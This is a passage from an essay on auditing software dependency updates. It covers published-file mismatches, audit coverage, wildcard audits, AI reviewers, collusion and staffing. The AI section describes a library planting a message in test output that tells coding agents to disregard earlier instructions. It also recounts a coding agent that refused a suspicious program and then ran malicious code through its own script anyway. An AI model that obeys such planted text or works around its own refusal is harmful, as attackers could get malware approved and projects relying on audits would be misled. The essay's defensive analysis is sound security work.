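Even for a project that already uses 1.4.2, reading only the twelve lines may not be enough. One of them might call a previously unused function in 1.4.2 that downloads and runs a program. Mozilla's *Audit Entries* therefore requires a delta auditor to read enough of the older version to be sure that the change preserves the criteria.

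### Why the audit must cover the published file

An auditor who reads only the repository may miss code that users will install. The table shows where attackers put the malicious code in four earlier attacks.

| Release | Location of the malicious part | What an auditor would have had to examine |
|---|---|---|
| axios 1.14.1 | A newly added dependency | The dependency list and the added package |
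| flatmap-stream 0.1.1 | Encrypted code in an indirect dependency | Every new release in the dependency tree |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | A folder found only in the built files | The built files for each operating system |
| xz | Build instructions found only in the release archives, and a payload in test data | The archives, including the test data |

cargo-vet shows auditors the published crate for this reason. Packages on npm and PyPI are harder to audit because they more often contain files that are not in the repository. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how often this happens. They took up to ten recent updates of each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on four registries and compared the published files with the source code. They also calculated how much of the changed code somebody other than its author had reviewed before release. The table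 gives their results for three of the registries.

| | Rust | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with a file missing from the repository | 1.9% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Median number of lines changed | 76 | 25 | 77 |
| Median share of changed code reviewed | 42.9% | 5.9% | 52.7% |
| Updates with no reviewed code | 32.9% | 48.9% | 30.0% |

Most of the extra files are probably harmless. On npm, 89% were JavaScript-related, and build tools may have generated many of them from the source code. But such code may be almost unreadable to an auditor, because a build tool can put a whole program on one long line. Twelve changed lines of source might appear as a single changed line of 50,000 characters. The auditor would do better to read the source and require that rebuilding it produces the same files as the published package. Rust packages rarely have this problem, so audits would probably take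 more work on npm than they do with cargo-vet.

The figures for reviewed code make outside audits look more valuable. For nearly half of the npm updates, an auditor might have been the first person other than the author to read the changes. The npm figures could be too low, because the researchers could not trace generated code back to a review. But the median share of reviewed code was only 6.1% even among npm updates in which every file and line matched the repository. The data are from 2021, and maintainers may review more code now.

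### Coverage, effort and quality

Few developers review their dependencies themselves. *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 contributors to popular Rust packages, and only 24% said they always or often review changes before adding or updating a dependency. Many of the others said they had too many dependencies or relied on the community to notice problems. The share among all Rust developers may be even lower, because the researchers invited only well-connected contributors and 14% of them replied.

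Shared audits are not yet common either. Lib.rs listed about 13,900 monthly downloads for cargo-vet in January 2026 and about 400 for cargo-crev in spring 2025. Automated builds may account for many of these, so the number of projects that use either tool could be much smaller.

An audit can take little effort if the auditor is looking only for obvious malware. According to ChromeOS's *cargo-vet* guide, somebody mildly familiar with Rust should be able to skim a crate of 1,000 lines in under five minutes. At that speed, a 134-line change would take less than a minute. Under the guide, auditors don't need to review the logic in detail, and they can skip tests because ChromeOS never runs them. An auditor following this advice might have skipped the test data where the xz attacker hid the payload, but could still have found the build instructions that unpacked it.

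Entries in Mozilla's published audit file vary widely in detail. One auditor wrote that most changes to an audio library concerned error handling and that the new unsafe code appeared sound. Many other entries give only the version numbers, the criterion and the auditor's name, so a reader cannot tell how long the audit took.

Some entries do not involve reading a new release. A wildcard audit approves every version that a named account publishes between two dates. In one, a developer vouches for a crate with the note "I am the author of this crate." Some wildcard audits in a copy of the file from September 2025 ran until February 2026, so they approved releases that did not exist yet. An attacker who stole one of those accounts could have published malware that cargo-vet would have accepted immediately. In September 2026, Willison quoted a warning from Rust's security team about a campaign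 to take over the devices and accounts of people who own popular crates. A policy that lifts cooldowns should therefore ignore wildcard audits.

In *Cargo Sherlock*, Hassnain, Basu and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the value of an audit. Their tool scores a crate by the assumptions a user must make to believe it is safe, on a scale where 100 means trusting it for no reason. By default, relying on an audit of the exact version has a weight of 5, an audit of an earlier version 20, and a high download count at least 25. Trusting a well-known author also has a weight of 5, so a malicious release from that author's stolen account could score as well as an audited one. The researchers chose these weights by trial and error.

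No known study has measured what share of malicious releases these audits catch, or how soon after publication the audits appear. Timing is critical for urgent fixes, but organisations tend to audit a release when they want to update to it, which may be weeks later. Mozilla's file does not record the dates of delta audits. There is even less evidence for npm and PyPI, where no known study has measured the coverage, effort or quality of shared audits.

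### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could examine most small changes within minutes of publication, at any hour. *llm reviews in cargo crev* describes how AI reviews revived crev, a project dpc started in 2018. dpc lost enthusiasm for it around 2020 because developers had no time for another unpaid duty. After reading that AI models had begun to produce useful security reports for the Linux kernel and curl, dpc added AI-assisted reviews to cargo-crev. An agent picks a dependency, reviews it and adds it to a script that a person can use to check and sign all the reviews. Each review is labeled as AI-assisted, so other users can choose to ignore it.

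dpc argues that it is very hard to hide code that steals keys in a package that is supposed to format units. This is convincing for packages with a narrow purpose. It is less so for LiteLLM, which handles secret keys and sends data over the internet as part of its normal work.

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what an AI auditor can miss. It describes an agent that audits crates that call C or C++ code, looking for programming mistakes rather than malware. Independent searches of the same code turned up different defects, so the paper suggests running several in parallel and having a separate agent judge each suspected defect. A person then reviews the findings. Because searches differ, a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe.

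In the earlier model with the slower attackers, raising the share of urgent fixes that skip a three-day wait from 20% to 80% would save 0.003 per release. AI reviewers that achieved this would be worth using unless they also approved an extra third of all poisoned releases. That standard may be harder to meet than it sounds, because attackers can test their malware against a public model before publishing it, as they can with public scanners.

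Using two AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of poisoned releases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If half of each reviewer's misses are attacks that would fool both, both miss about 5%. If the two organisations use the same model with similar instructions, the figure could approach 10%, although the project would still see two signatures. Attestations should therefore name the model, and a policy could require one human reviewer or two models from different developers.

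The rustc-dev-guide, a handbook for people who work on Rust's compiler, warns that AI models sometimes prefer text written by a model, especially by the same model. It treats AI reviews as advisory and says that the model that wrote a change should not be its only reviewer. This applies to urgent fixes because a maintainer may well have used AI to write them.

The code under review can also contain text meant to influence the reviewer. Nesbitt gives the example of jqwik, a testing library whose maintainer added a message to its test output telling coding agents to disregard their earlier instructions and the test results. The maintainer wants to discourage the use of AI, but an attacker could use the same method to tell a reviewer that a file is safe to skip.

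Running the code is riskier than reading it. Nesbitt describes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which a coding agent refused to run a suspicious program from an archive. The agent then wrote its own Python script in the same folder, and the script loaded a malicious file from the archive because the file shared its name with a standard Python module. If an audit agent with access to the signing key made this mistake, the attacker could sign a favourable audit of the malware. The agent should work in a sandbox without internet access or secrets, and the key should stay outside it.

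Some companies leave the final decision to a person. *AI-assisted vetting of software packages*, from the defence technology company Helsing, describes using a small model to scan thousands of packages and a larger one to examine whatever the small model flags. If both consider a package malicious, a security engineer decides. This saves the engineers a lot of time, but neither they nor the larger model examine malware that the small model misses. For an urgent fix, it would be safer to send the whole change to both the larger model and a person, which is practical because there are far fewer urgent fixes than packages.

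### Rubber-stamping and collusion

Auditors under pressure may sign without reading. The signing script in cargo-crev could make this easier, because a tired developer can approve ten AI reviews in one sitting. Mozilla encourages naming auditors partly because it gives them some reason to be careful. Some organisations also limit who may certify what. Fuchsia, an operating system project at Google, lets any trusted developer certify a crate as safe to run or deploy, but only specialists may assess the risk of its unsafe code.

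A better check would be for the organisation running an audit scheme to occasionally slip harmless imitation malware into the review queue and publish how many auditors noticed it. No such results exist for cargo-vet or cargo-crev.

Collusion is harder to detect. An attacker could spend a year writing honest reviews before approving one malicious release, much as event-stream's new maintainer began with harmless changes. A second signature adds little if both signing organisations hire the same contractor. If an auditor approves malware, signed attestations at least let every project find the other releases that auditor approved. Being traceable in this way could deter a company with a reputation to lose, but not someone using a throwaway identity.

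Nesbitt suggests requiring a fresh review when a package changes its publisher or source repository. The example policy could apply this by keeping the cooldown in place for the first few releases from a new publisher. This would require the registry to publish reliable records of who gained control and when.

ChromeOS shares its own audits with the public but cannot automatically accept audits from outside, because Google's security rules require Google employees to review imported crates. Few smaller projects could review all their dependencies themselves, so they have less choice about relying on other people's audits.

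### Responsibility and payment

If two auditors approve a malicious release, users may want to hold them responsible. In cargo-vet, auditors certify only that they reviewed certain code against certain criteria. Google likewise advises projects to consider how the facts in an audit relate to their own needs. Volunteers who could be sued for missing a line would be wise not to publish audits.

purplesyringa, in *no one owes you supply chain security*, argues that responsibility lies with the people who use a package, since volunteers run most of the registry and cannot offer the security of a small, privately funded one. Some of the developers whom Hamer and colleagues surveyed similarly said that nobody should expect such work from volunteers without a support contract. These are fair objections to demanding free audits. But if every user has to audit every package, thousands of people will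 read the same twelve lines, or more likely none of them will.

The shared review service that Nesbitt favours would pay people to do this work once for everyone. These reviewers could promise to respond within a few hours and accept limited liability by contract. That liability would give them a reason to refuse large or unclear changes and leave those to the ordinary cooldown.

The staffing needed for shared audits looks manageable on a rough estimate. Before the surge of 2026, GitHub published about 70 reviewed advisories a week. If two people each spent an hour on every fix, that would take 140 hours a week, or four full-time reviewers. At the May 2026 rate of about 350 advisories a week, it would take 20 reviewers. An hour per fix is a guess, many of those fixes are not urgent, and AI could do some of the reading. But keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes about five people,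 so two independent organisations would need ten between them, even in a week with no urgent fixes.
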